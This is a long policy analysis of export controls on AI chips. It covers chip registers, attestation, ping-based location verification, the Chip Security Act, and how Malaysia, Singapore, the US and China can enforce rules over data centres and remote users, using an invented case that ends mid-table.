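Suppose a seller reports 1,000 H200s for one American-owned data centre in Malaysia and 1,000 for another in Thailand, and 200 H200s later turn up in Shenzhen. BIS could not tell from the reports which data centre the chips came from, if either. It would have to ask the seller for its sales records. The reports also cover only the customers that BIS worries about least.

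BIS already requires more detail for certain exports of high-performance computers. Under § 743.2, the exporter must report quantities by model number and serial number, give the end user's name and address, and certify that the information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. Adding serial numbers to the reports on AI chips would therefore have a precedent, and sellers usually keep these numbers anyway for warranty purposes. The filing instructions for the new reports are on BIS's web page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, and BIS warns that they may change.

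### Licences for named devices

A licence can limit what may happen to a chip as well as require a record of what has happened, which is all a register provides. If BIS licensed an operator under § 744.24 to rent 800 H100s to a firm with a Shanghai parent, it could restrict the licence to specific chips, identified by their public keys. It could also require the operator to have those chips attest every month and to report any transfer in advance.

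The condition would have to put the burden on the licence holder. A smuggler in Shenzhen has no reason to let a stolen chip respond to BIS. But if every licensed chip has to respond each month, a chip that doesn't respond counts as missing until the operator accounts for it. This would have been useful at Megaspeed, where some equipment was still in boxes. A boxed chip cannot respond, so the operator would have had to plug it in or open the box.

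Reports of broken chips also need checking. If 5 per cent of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre failed each year (an assumed rate), the operator would replace 500 a year. A dishonest operator could sell 100 working chips and report them among the failures. A rule could require operators to return failed chips to the maker or send proof from an approved recycler, and Nvidia could then revoke the chips' certificates. A chip with a revoked certificate would fail later checks, but a customer who did not check could still use it to train models.

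Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers went further in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They considered chips that need a digital operating licence, which an authority would have to renew periodically for the chip to keep working properly. Such a licence would be largely self-enforcing, but it would also let the authority disable a foreign customer's equipment. An ordinary licence with a list of chips attached gives nobody that power, and the company faces a penalty if it breaks the terms.

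### What identity leaves open

Attestation shows which chip responded. In the hypothetical case, the same chip would produce an equally valid signature for a Malaysian bank and for the firm with the Shanghai parent. Nvidia's certificate covers the hardware and cannot identify the current owner, since the chip may have been resold. A valid signature also does not show where the chip is. The rack in Shanghai could presumably have passed the same check there as in Malaysia, unless the verifier had also measured its location.

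People have to report everything else to the register. If the Singapore company sells its chips without reporting the sale, its entry will be wrong. But when someone later finds one of the chips, the register will show the last company that accepted responsibility for it, and investigators can ask that company what happened. A shell company may have disappeared by then, but the seller that supplied it with 1,000 chips probably still exists.

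### Cost, privacy and trust in the chipmaker

In July 2025, two trade associations, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, told a House committee that the proposed Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were "burdensome", according to Transformer. They wanted a review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated.

The technical cost of verifying identity alone is probably modest, because Nvidia's recent chips already support attestation. Even the 12 hours of fingerprinting for daily checks would cost about $35 per chip at an assumed rent of $3 an hour, compared with an assumed chip price of $30,000. The administrative work is a stronger objection, since somebody has to record transfers, correct mistakes and investigate chips that do not respond. The investigations would be the expensive part for BIS, which has so few officers abroad.

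One privacy worry is that a complete register would show how much computing power each company has, which its competitors would like to know. Another is that fingerprints can identify people's devices without their consent. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a website could use small manufacturing differences in graphics chips to distinguish computers that other methods could not tell apart. It warned hardware and software designers not to let such techniques erode users' privacy.

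A register limited to data centre chips would avoid most of the danger to individuals, because few people keep chips like the H200 at home. Its entries could also stay confidential, with inspectors learning only whether a particular chip is at its recorded location. Attestation does not require the verifier to see a tenant's data or programs. The commercial information would still be held in one place, though, and a foreign operator might not want it held in Washington.

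ITI, a trade association of technology companies, argued in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government tracking mandate would create the impression of growing American control and push customers towards other suppliers. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has replied that the chips contain no kill switches or back doors. Identity checks need neither, but a customer who distrusts the US government may not care about the difference. A register run by the host country or an international body might be easier to accept, but BIS would have less control over it.

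Trusting the chipmaker is the hardest of these problems. Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the approved measurements and runs a service that checks the results. Intel's own attestation service relies on Nvidia's to verify Nvidia chips and gives no result if Nvidia's is unavailable. A regulator that relied on Nvidia in the same way would depend on a company that sells the chips and that for a time denied there was any evidence of diversion.

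An outsider such as a regulator could reduce this dependence by checking signatures on its own computers, using the certificates Nvidia makes available through a public web service. It would still have to trust that Nvidia had not certified a key that belonged to no real chip. To guard against this, it could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips that left the factory. BIS already requires chip factories to file quarterly reports with the product names and quantities of the advanced chips they sell to certain designers. These reports would be enough to compare totals but not to match a certificate to a chip.

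## Measured location: testing where a chip is

Most of what a regulator knows about a chip's location comes from the destination the seller declares and the entry the operator makes in a register. A *measured* location comes from a test on the chip itself, so it can contradict those records. Attestation alone does not test location, but timing the chip's signature can, because the signature takes longer to arrive from further away.

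Satellite navigation works badly for locating AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, and that an operator could fake them. Internet addresses are also unreliable, since an operator can route a chip's traffic through a machine in another country.

### Timing the reply

*Delay-based* verification, also called ping-based verification, relies on *landmarks*, which are trusted servers at known places. One check goes like this:

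1. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives, and checks that it came from the right chip.
4. The verifier converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond (ms), so each millisecond of round trip allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. Light in ordinary optical fibre is about a third slower, which lowers the limit to 100 kilometres.

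The table applies this to a landmark in Singapore.

| Reply time | Greatest distance, vacuum | Greatest distance, fibre | Large Chinese cities within the vacuum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | None |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | None |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Shenzhen, Guangzhou |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | Shanghai and Beijing as well |

A reply within 2 ms rules out China, because even Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A reply after 30 ms doesn't usefully narrow down the location, because the chip could be in Beijing or just across the strait in Malaysia on a slow network.

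An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but no network trick can make it seem closer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a verifier can conclude little from a slow one. Because congestion can only add time, the verifier can send a hundred challenges and use the fastest reply.

The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to calculate its signature. If that takes 20 ms, it adds 3,000 kilometres to the bound and ruins the test. The verifier can subtract the shortest time that this model of chip needs, but subtracting more would let a distant chip pass.

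The delay a verifier can tolerate depends on geography. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within about 13 ms, it cannot be in Hainan. The round trip to a chip in Kuala Lumpur, 310 kilometres away, takes just over 3 ms by perfectly straight fibre, which leaves about 10 ms for detours, switches and signing. The limit is much tighter in Hanoi, which is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out China.

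A regulator only has to establish that the chip is not in a forbidden country, so it does not need the street address. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, calls this "The Anti-Smuggling Geolocation Problem" in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which uses Japan and China as its case study.

All of this assumes that nobody has copied the chip's key. Fingerprints would avoid that weakness, but they make distance harder to infer from the reply time. A run in the experiment by Tee and Happel took about 2.9 seconds, long enough for light to reach the Moon and return. A verifier would have to know the length of each run to within a few milliseconds to learn anything about distance on Earth.

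### Tests and deployments

The method has had little public testing on AI chips. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100s, using landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a service that rents out ordinary servers, but doesn't give the number of chips, the distances or the error rates. The demonstration is evidence that the exchange works, but it doesn't show how often the test would fail to clear a chip that is where it should be. Google also reportedly tracks its own AI chips for security, but its task is easier than a regulator's because it controls the buildings and the networks.

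Nvidia has built its own version, which it demonstrated privately before release, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The software is optional for customers to install. It uses the confidential-computing functions of recent chips and estimates location from the communication delay to servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia planned to support Blackwell chips first and was looking for ways to support older generations, including the H100 and H200.

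In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it would work against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

A year later Nvidia was more open about this. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, it announced that it would require *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool would verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia would also check sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* puts the coverage at more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a real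 deployment, but by May Commerce had approved almost nine times as many chips for Chinese buyers alone.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a customer that refuses. Nvidia could presumably stop selling to that customer, as it did with Megaspeed. It is also unclear who counts as a neocloud. Megaspeed fits the description well, but Indosat, which bought the Jakarta racks, is a telecom company that also rents out AI chips.

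Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have made the most thorough comparison of methods. They found that ping-based verification and physical inspection were the two best methods, and that pings did better in a cost-benefit analysis. They recommend combining a ping system with a small number of inspections.

The IAPS cost estimates that Transformer cites make this plausible. Updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. A worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure comes to only $125 a year for each of the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers. Renting existing servers, as in the H100 demonstration, should cost less.

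### The Chip Security Act

BIS's abandoned Diffusion Rule encouraged voluntary location verification by giving large data centre operators a standing authorisation if, among other conditions, they could verify that chips had not left the intended country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS explicitly accepted delay-based verification for this. The *Chip Security Act* would make some form of location verification compulsory for exported AI chips.

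Bill Huizenga introduced the House bill on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, a Democrat, as co-lead. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, names Tom Cotton as the sponsor of the Senate companion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement from Huizenga's office.

Huizenga then offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, sets out this timetable:

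| Time after enactment | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Begin to assess possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Report its recommendations to Congress |
| 270 days | Propose regulations |
| One year | Issue a final rule and require a mechanism for every covered chip sent to or moved within a foreign country |
| Two years, then annually for three years | Assess whether the mechanisms need improving |

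Location measurement is only one way to comply. The text's definition of a "chip security mechanism" covers ping-based verification through a trusted landmark, periodic on-site audits, and signed statements from American-owned operators that they still have all their chips and control them securely. Commerce may accept other mechanisms and set different requirements for different regions and companies, so Amazon might sign a statement while a new company in Malaysia has to verify its chips' location by ping.

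The bill has become milder in Congress. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the original with the March version and finds that the deadline for requiring a mechanism went from 180 days to a year. Better mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. The March text required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. The June text says only that the rule "may" do so. Without that duty, a company could learn that 500 chips had stopped responding and not tell BIS.

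The June text also lets Commerce keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current end user. Rehman wants this to be compulsory. Even if record-keeping stays optional, the provision would give BIS clear authority to build the kind of register it now lacks.

As of 4 December 2026 the Act was not law, but it was as likely to pass as the AI Overwatch Act, which was due to go into the same defence bill. Eastland reports that the bills had changed little and that the Act requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the Act becomes law this month with the June deadlines, exported chips will need a mechanism by December 2027.

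### Feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Foster has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

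Foster sponsors the bill, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence. Nvidia's announcement of 30 November is much stronger, because a company that requires foreign customers to report their chips' locations can hardly claim that the task is infeasible.

The "untested" complaint is fairer, because little has been published about error rates. Some critics of the original 180-day deadline pointed out that a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years. That matters less now, because the June text does not direct Commerce to mandate any location mechanism that needs new hardware. IAPS thought a software version could be ready in as little as six months.

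### Back doors and kill switches

Nvidia has campaigned with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A *back door* is a hidden way into a device, and a *kill switch* would let someone disable it remotely. China's top cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems. Beijing would have reason to discredit a tool meant to keep smuggled chips out of China, but a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia might share the concern without that motive.

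Supporters reply that a ping, like an identity check, needs none of these things and does not expose a tenant's data. The ping reveals only which chip answered and roughly how far it could be from the landmark. This argument is convincing for a bare ping but less so for Nvidia's tool, which also collects information about the chips' health and performance. A customer could reasonably accept the ping but object to sharing that information.

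*The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. The June text says only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, or meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. This clause would not ban kill switches, and if Commerce had the power to require one under another law, it would keep that power. Supporters say they don't want kill switches either, so they would lose nothing from a plain prohibition, and it would give foreign customers a better reason to believe them.

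### Foreign buyers

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a congressman who voted for satellite export restrictions in 1998 warns against repeating them. He recalls that Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American restrictions. Like the trade association ITI, he expects tracking to drive customers away. He cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

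The satellite story is a serious warning, because buyers designed around a rule that Congress had meant to protect American technology. But rules written for missiles burden a buyer far more than a signed reply to a landmark does. The Huawei figure does little to support his argument, because those sales were in China, where buyers have faced far greater obstacles to getting American chips than tracking. A better test would be whether customers in Malaysia or Brazil leave Nvidia now that it requires some of them to use Fleet Intelligence, but it is too early to tell.

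Tracking could also make American chips easier to buy. The original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, suggested that better security might allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to foreign partners. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with a mechanism. Law-abiding operators would then benefit from tracking, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also argues, because they could prove that their chips had not been diverted. The mechanism would be mandatory, but easier exports are so far only a possibility.

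If the predicted harm occurs, Commerce could waive the requirements. It would have to find, among other things, that the requirements placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, and send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days in advance.

### Chips that do not reply

A chip that is switched off cannot answer a ping. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the method offers little visibility during shipping and warehousing, before the chips are installed. Smugglers can exploit this by diverting chips in transit, so that the first check never takes place. If someone had set a start date, the regulator would at least know that chips due to start work in Malaysia in March had not answered by April.

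A chip may fail to respond to a location check for many innocent reasons. It may have broken, or the operator may be moving it to another rack. A firewall may be blocking the landmark, or the operator may keep the whole cluster off the internet to protect a customer's secrets. A smuggled chip would also not respond, so the verifier can't tell from the lack of a response alone which of these has happened.

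Even a low failure rate creates a lot of work. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips did not respond in a given week, somebody would have to account for 1,000 chips. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expects the Act to add work for ten full-time BIS employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031 (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). If those ten handled every failure, each would have 100 chips to account for per week, on top of writing regulations and processing licences. In practice, operators would have to explain most of the failures. Because single chips ordinarily fail, BIS would look for patterns that warrant a visit, such as five racks that stop responding on the same night.

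For such cases, IAPS suggests using pings first, then a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper, but an operator can stage it or fabricate it with AI. A visit is harder to fake if the operator does not know when it will happen. The Act mentions "periodic" audits, but Rehman objects that these need not be unannounced, so an operator could prepare the site beforehand.

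The rack in Shanghai came to light about a year after Gigabyte says it shipped the rack to Malaysia. With weekly checks, a verifier could have noticed within days that the rack had stopped responding. If its new owner had connected it anyway, its replies would have taken at least 25 ms to reach Singapore, much too long to show that it was still in Malaysia.

Detecting the loss would not have recovered the rack. Infobae points out that the Act would let the authorities locate chips but not disable those that had gone to the wrong place. Foster says he will propose a stricter law next year, under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate and have to verify it before connecting. That would be close to the kill switch that supporters of the present bill say they do not want.

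### The user's location

The argument from address to use assumes that a chip stays where the seller shipped it and that people use its computing power there. Delay-based verification can check the first assumption but not the second. The 32 racks in Jakarta would have responded correctly and promptly to every ping from a nearby landmark while INF Tech used them from China.

The June text of the Chip Security Act reflects this division, perhaps by accident. Commerce's first assessment has to look for ways to verify whether a chip has been illegally "diverted or accessed", but the compulsory mechanism only has to verify whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. Other measures, such as the Remote Access Security Act and the November 2026 rule, cover remote users. Nvidia supports giving that rule explicit authority in federal law, according to CBS News, so the company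 now accepts, at least in principle, that both chip location and remote access need regulating.

The same test would not locate users by timing the replies of whoever logs in, because it relies on a key that cannot leave the chip, and a customer's login key is meant to be portable. An engineer in Shanghai can put her login key on a rented computer in Singapore and control that computer from her desk. A landmark in Singapore would then get a reply within a millisecond or two, but that time would reflect the distance to the rented computer, not to the engineer.

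## What the host country can still do

The third premise of the argument from address to use is that whoever uses a chip answers to the authorities where the chip is located. Malaysian police cannot question an engineer at her desk in Shanghai, so the premise fails for remote users. It holds much better for the company that runs the data centre. The Singapore company in the invented case has servers, staff and a power supply in Malaysia, and the Malaysian authorities can reach all of them. With a legal basis, they can search the building, copy the login records, seize the chips or order the electricity company to disconnect the site. No other government can ordinarily do any of this without Malaysia's consent.

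### Making rules and enforcing them

International law distinguishes the power to make rules from the power to enforce them, for instance by arresting someone or seizing property. A state may make some rules about conduct abroad, but it may enforce them only on its own territory unless the other state agrees.

In the classic case, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1927 that Turkey had not broken international law by applying its criminal law to him. But the court also said that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore there, but it could not have sent police to France to arrest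 him.

A state also needs some connection to the conduct it regulates. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) takes the main grounds from a standard American summary of the law. The territorial principle covers conduct on a state's own soil and conduct abroad that has substantial effects within the state, such as a price-fixing deal in Zurich that raises prices in Chicago. The nationality principle covers a state's own citizens and companies wherever they are, so the United States can regulate how Amazon runs a data centre in Malaysia. The protective principle covers conduct by foreigners abroad that threatens the state's security, such as counterfeiting its currency.

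The November 2026 rule requires a foreign owner or operator to get a licence before it gives covered companies large amounts of computing power on chips it already has. In the hypothetical case, the operator is Singaporean and the building is in Malaysia, so the United States can't base this requirement on territory or nationality. A model trained there might one day help someone attack an American hospital, but that effect is speculative when the rental starts. The protective principle fits the security reasons that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives, but applying it to every large rental, including one for a model that reads X-rays, is a stretch.

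BIS relies instead on the American origin of the technology, which is not one of these grounds. Other governments have long disputed that it is enough. The dispute has limited practical effect because BIS mostly enforces its rules at home, by refusing licences and penalising American suppliers, which it can do without any other government's permission.

### Three answers to who controls AI compute

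Many governments try to gain control over AI compute by attracting data centres. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, divides this control into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the results of a study of nine public cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and three smaller European companies. The study counted *cloud regions*, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of 225 regions, 132 had AI chips, and these were in only 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine could presumably only run them.

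Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic based on the study, puts American chipmakers' share of the world's AI chips at more than 95 per cent, but the study counts regions and is unlikely to have counted chips directly. According to the graphic, only the United States and China have AI chips from domestic suppliers.

The study counts regions, so a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with fifty thousand. Its nine providers don't include Indosat or Megaspeed, so it would miss the racks that INF Tech rented in Jakarta. The study is better evidence of where the big cloud companies operate than of where Chinese customers go to avoid American providers.

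Richardson and colleagues covered a wider range of operators. They collected public reports on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024, and used the money invested as a rough measure of computing power.

| Home of the operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
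| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Every AI project for which they could find out the type of chip used American-designed GPUs. They also estimated how much of the world's computing power the United States could make rules about, either because it is on American soil or because an American company operates it. They took the American share of capacity to be 54 per cent and applied their 48 per cent to the rest:

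0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

This is a very rough figure. The 54 per cent comes from a survey of the largest data centres, while the 48 per cent measures investment, some of it in buildings not yet built. Richardson and colleagues could not identify the operators behind over a third of that investment. They also warn that a claim to jurisdiction is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

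The chip in the invented case counts as Malaysian by territory, Singaporean by operator and American by chip supplier. Malaysia can shut the site down today, Singapore can give orders to the company's directors, and the United States can refuse to supply the next batch. None of these classifications takes the tenant into account. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The government cannot yet check this because its trade ministry has no details of operators' customers in China.

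### Malaysia's permits and disclosure plans

Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. The Sun's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* reports an investment bank's view that the rule had "zero impact" on data centres because it applies only to chips that leave. Importing the chips did not require a licence, and data centres did not have to disclose their users. The rule therefore addressed the diversion of chips but not remote access to them.

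Malaysia's permit rule may still help in the case of the rack in Shanghai. Gigabyte says it shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025, when the rule was already in force. If so, whoever sent it on either had a Malaysian permit or broke Malaysian law. If there was no permit, Malaysia could prosecute under its own law, without having to enforce another country's. This assumes that "US origin" includes American chips made in Taiwan. If it doesn't, the rule would achieve little.

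Malaysian authorities have much less legal basis to act when chips stay in the country. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that if Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had bought GPUs for its own data centres, "then I cannot see what law that we need to use", according to bdnews24's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry said it had not cleared any company and was checking with customs whether any chips had been re-exported. The authorities can physically enter a data centre that rents chips to a Chinese company, but that is of little use if the rental breaks no Malaysian law.

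Johari wants data centres to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. The Digital Ministry expects to put a data centre bill before Parliament in 2027. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) adds that the disclosure duty will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls and that the ministry also intends to collect information on customers.

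Electricity use is a good check on the number of chips, because 758 H100s in their servers draw roughly a megawatt. If an operator declares 758 H100s but uses five megawatts, the site must contain a lot of other equipment. Under the planned rule, however, the operator could say that the extra power goes to GPUs it does not have to declare. Requiring operators to declare all their AI chips would close this gap and avoid giving them a reason to prefer chips outside US control.

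Customer information will be harder to get. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the Malaysian press that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators provide only a building and power for other companies' machines and may not know who uses them. Tan suggests a confidential reporting channel, which would suit operators willing to name their customers to the ministry but not to competitors.

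Malaysia has also promised to tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve the companies that BIS blacklisted in November, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This could be more effective than the blacklisting itself, because the Entity List can stop a company from getting more chips, but only someone in Malaysia can evict it from a data centre there.

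### Singapore's use of its own law

Singapore does not enforce unilateral American controls, so it can act against a chip smuggler only for an offence under Singaporean law. This is why its server prosecutions rely on fraud law. Its export control statute, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, follows multilateral regimes, including United Nations Security Council measures, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*.

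Singapore can help Washington check how AI chips are used without accepting that American law applies in Singapore. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that his government could facilitate US checks on companies there, and that it knows "exactly" how data centres in Singapore use these chips (The Straits Times, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). That is a strong claim, but there are fewer chips to track than Nvidia's sales figures suggest because, as Wong pointed out, most of the chips billed to Singapore never enter the country.

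Both countries face limits on enforcement abroad. BIS needed Singapore's cooperation to visit Megaspeed, and Singapore's police needed American help to get records from Supermicro in California. According to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said Singapore began its investigation in February 2025 and realised only around June that BIS was interested in the same company. The two governments could have compared records during those four months.

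Singapore has responded to the November rule mainly by negotiating. Teo spoke to the head of BIS the day after the announcement, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

### Whether a supplier may set the terms

Defenders of the American rules argue that a country that can refuse to sell a technology can also set conditions on its sale. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", in VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Johari, the Malaysian trade minister, has accepted much the same argument. He said in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* that anyone who wants American GPUs has to comply with American rules, and he plans to inform all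 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements.

The argument is convincing for new sales, because an operator that orders chips in December 2026 can read the rule first and buy something else if it objects. The argument is weaker for chips bought in 2024, because the buyer could not have agreed to a condition that did not exist yet. BIS's published advice at the time was that renting out computing power was not an export.

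Critics say the rule also overrides the host country's own decisions. Malaysia lets its data centres serve Chinese customers, and the rule makes a large part of that business depend on permission from Washington. Chen, in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, sees the US as increasingly willing to act alone on chips, even at its partners' expense. Another complaint, raised in The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, is that the exclusion for American companies creates two classes of operator. Even if BIS has good reasons to trust Amazon more than a Singaporean company, a host government will struggle to explain this to its own companies.

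Host countries may also agree under economic pressure. Data centres and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion of investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the curbs could lower 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, which assumes a six-month disruption of data centres and a delay to a quarter of ongoing construction. A government in this position has good reason to say "we will comply", as Malaysia's second finance minister did, whatever it thinks of the rule.

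BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions as well as the loss of chips, and people and companies involved could face Entity List designations or temporary export bans. A supplier's right to set conditions on its chips can justify refusing to sell more of them, but not restricting imports unrelated to American technology, such as Malaysian furniture. Import restrictions would need a different justification, presumably that national security is worth the damage to trade.

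The data of Richardson and colleagues, which end in 2024, offer little support for the prediction that such rules will drive customers to non-American chips. A Malaysian operator might still choose Huawei to avoid licences and customer checks, but it could not be sure of avoiding American law. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, then changed the wording to a warning about the risks, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025).

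### Conflicting orders

Companies have had to choose between two governments' orders before. In 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign companies from supplying the Soviet Union with pipeline equipment based on American technology. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors anyway. The company obeyed France, which had power over its factory, and the US Commerce Department cut it off from American goods and technology. The administration lifted the pipeline ban that November, after its allies protested.

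China is now more likely than an American ally to give such an order. Its Foreign Ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", a term for one country's attempts to apply its law in others, according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persists. The threat may be serious, since China has recently retaliated against other American restrictions. According to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), it responded in August 2026 to restrictions on its telecoms and robotics companies, among others, by punishing six US entities and tightening controls on drone exports to the United States.

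China also has a legal procedure for forbidding compliance with foreign rules. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) explains the regulations of April 2026, known as Decree 835:

1. The Ministry of Justice assesses whether a foreign measure is improper. It considers international law, how closely the conduct is connected to the foreign state, and the harm to China.
2. If it finds the measure improper, it can order people and companies not to carry it out.
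3. Those who disobey can end up on a "malicious entity list" and face fines, frozen assets or bans on data transfers.

Chinese companies harmed by such a measure can also sue those who enforce it. The ministry has already used the regulations against two European Union investigations, one into the security equipment maker Nuctech and the other into JD.com's planned takeover of a German retailer, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026). In May 2026, under older rules, the Commerce Ministry forbade compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese refiners accused of dealing in Iranian oil. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied that those who ignored the sanctions would be sanctioned too.

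A similar order against the November rule would expose the Singapore company to punishment in China if it turned away the firm with the Shanghai parent, but keeping the firm without a licence would put the company's supply of chips at risk. Even checking the customer's owners could be risky, because a second regulation, Decree 834, subjects supply chain questionnaires and audits in China to closer scrutiny. Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction* (2026) stresses, however, that the decree does not ban legitimate checks.

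Under Decree 835, China also claims jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with the country. Beijing therefore objects to particular American uses of long-arm jurisdiction rather than to the practice itself. Its own enforcement has the same territorial limit. Beijing can freeze any bank account the Singapore company has in Shanghai, but it cannot make a data centre in Malaysia restore the tenant's login.

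### Who could stop the invented tenant

Suppose the tenant takes over 800 of the Singapore company's H100s in Malaysia and starts training a model, and nobody has applied for a US licence.

| Government | Ground for making a rule | What it can do without another government's help |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The chips and the building are on its territory | Search the site, seize the chips, cut the power, order the operator to evict the tenant |
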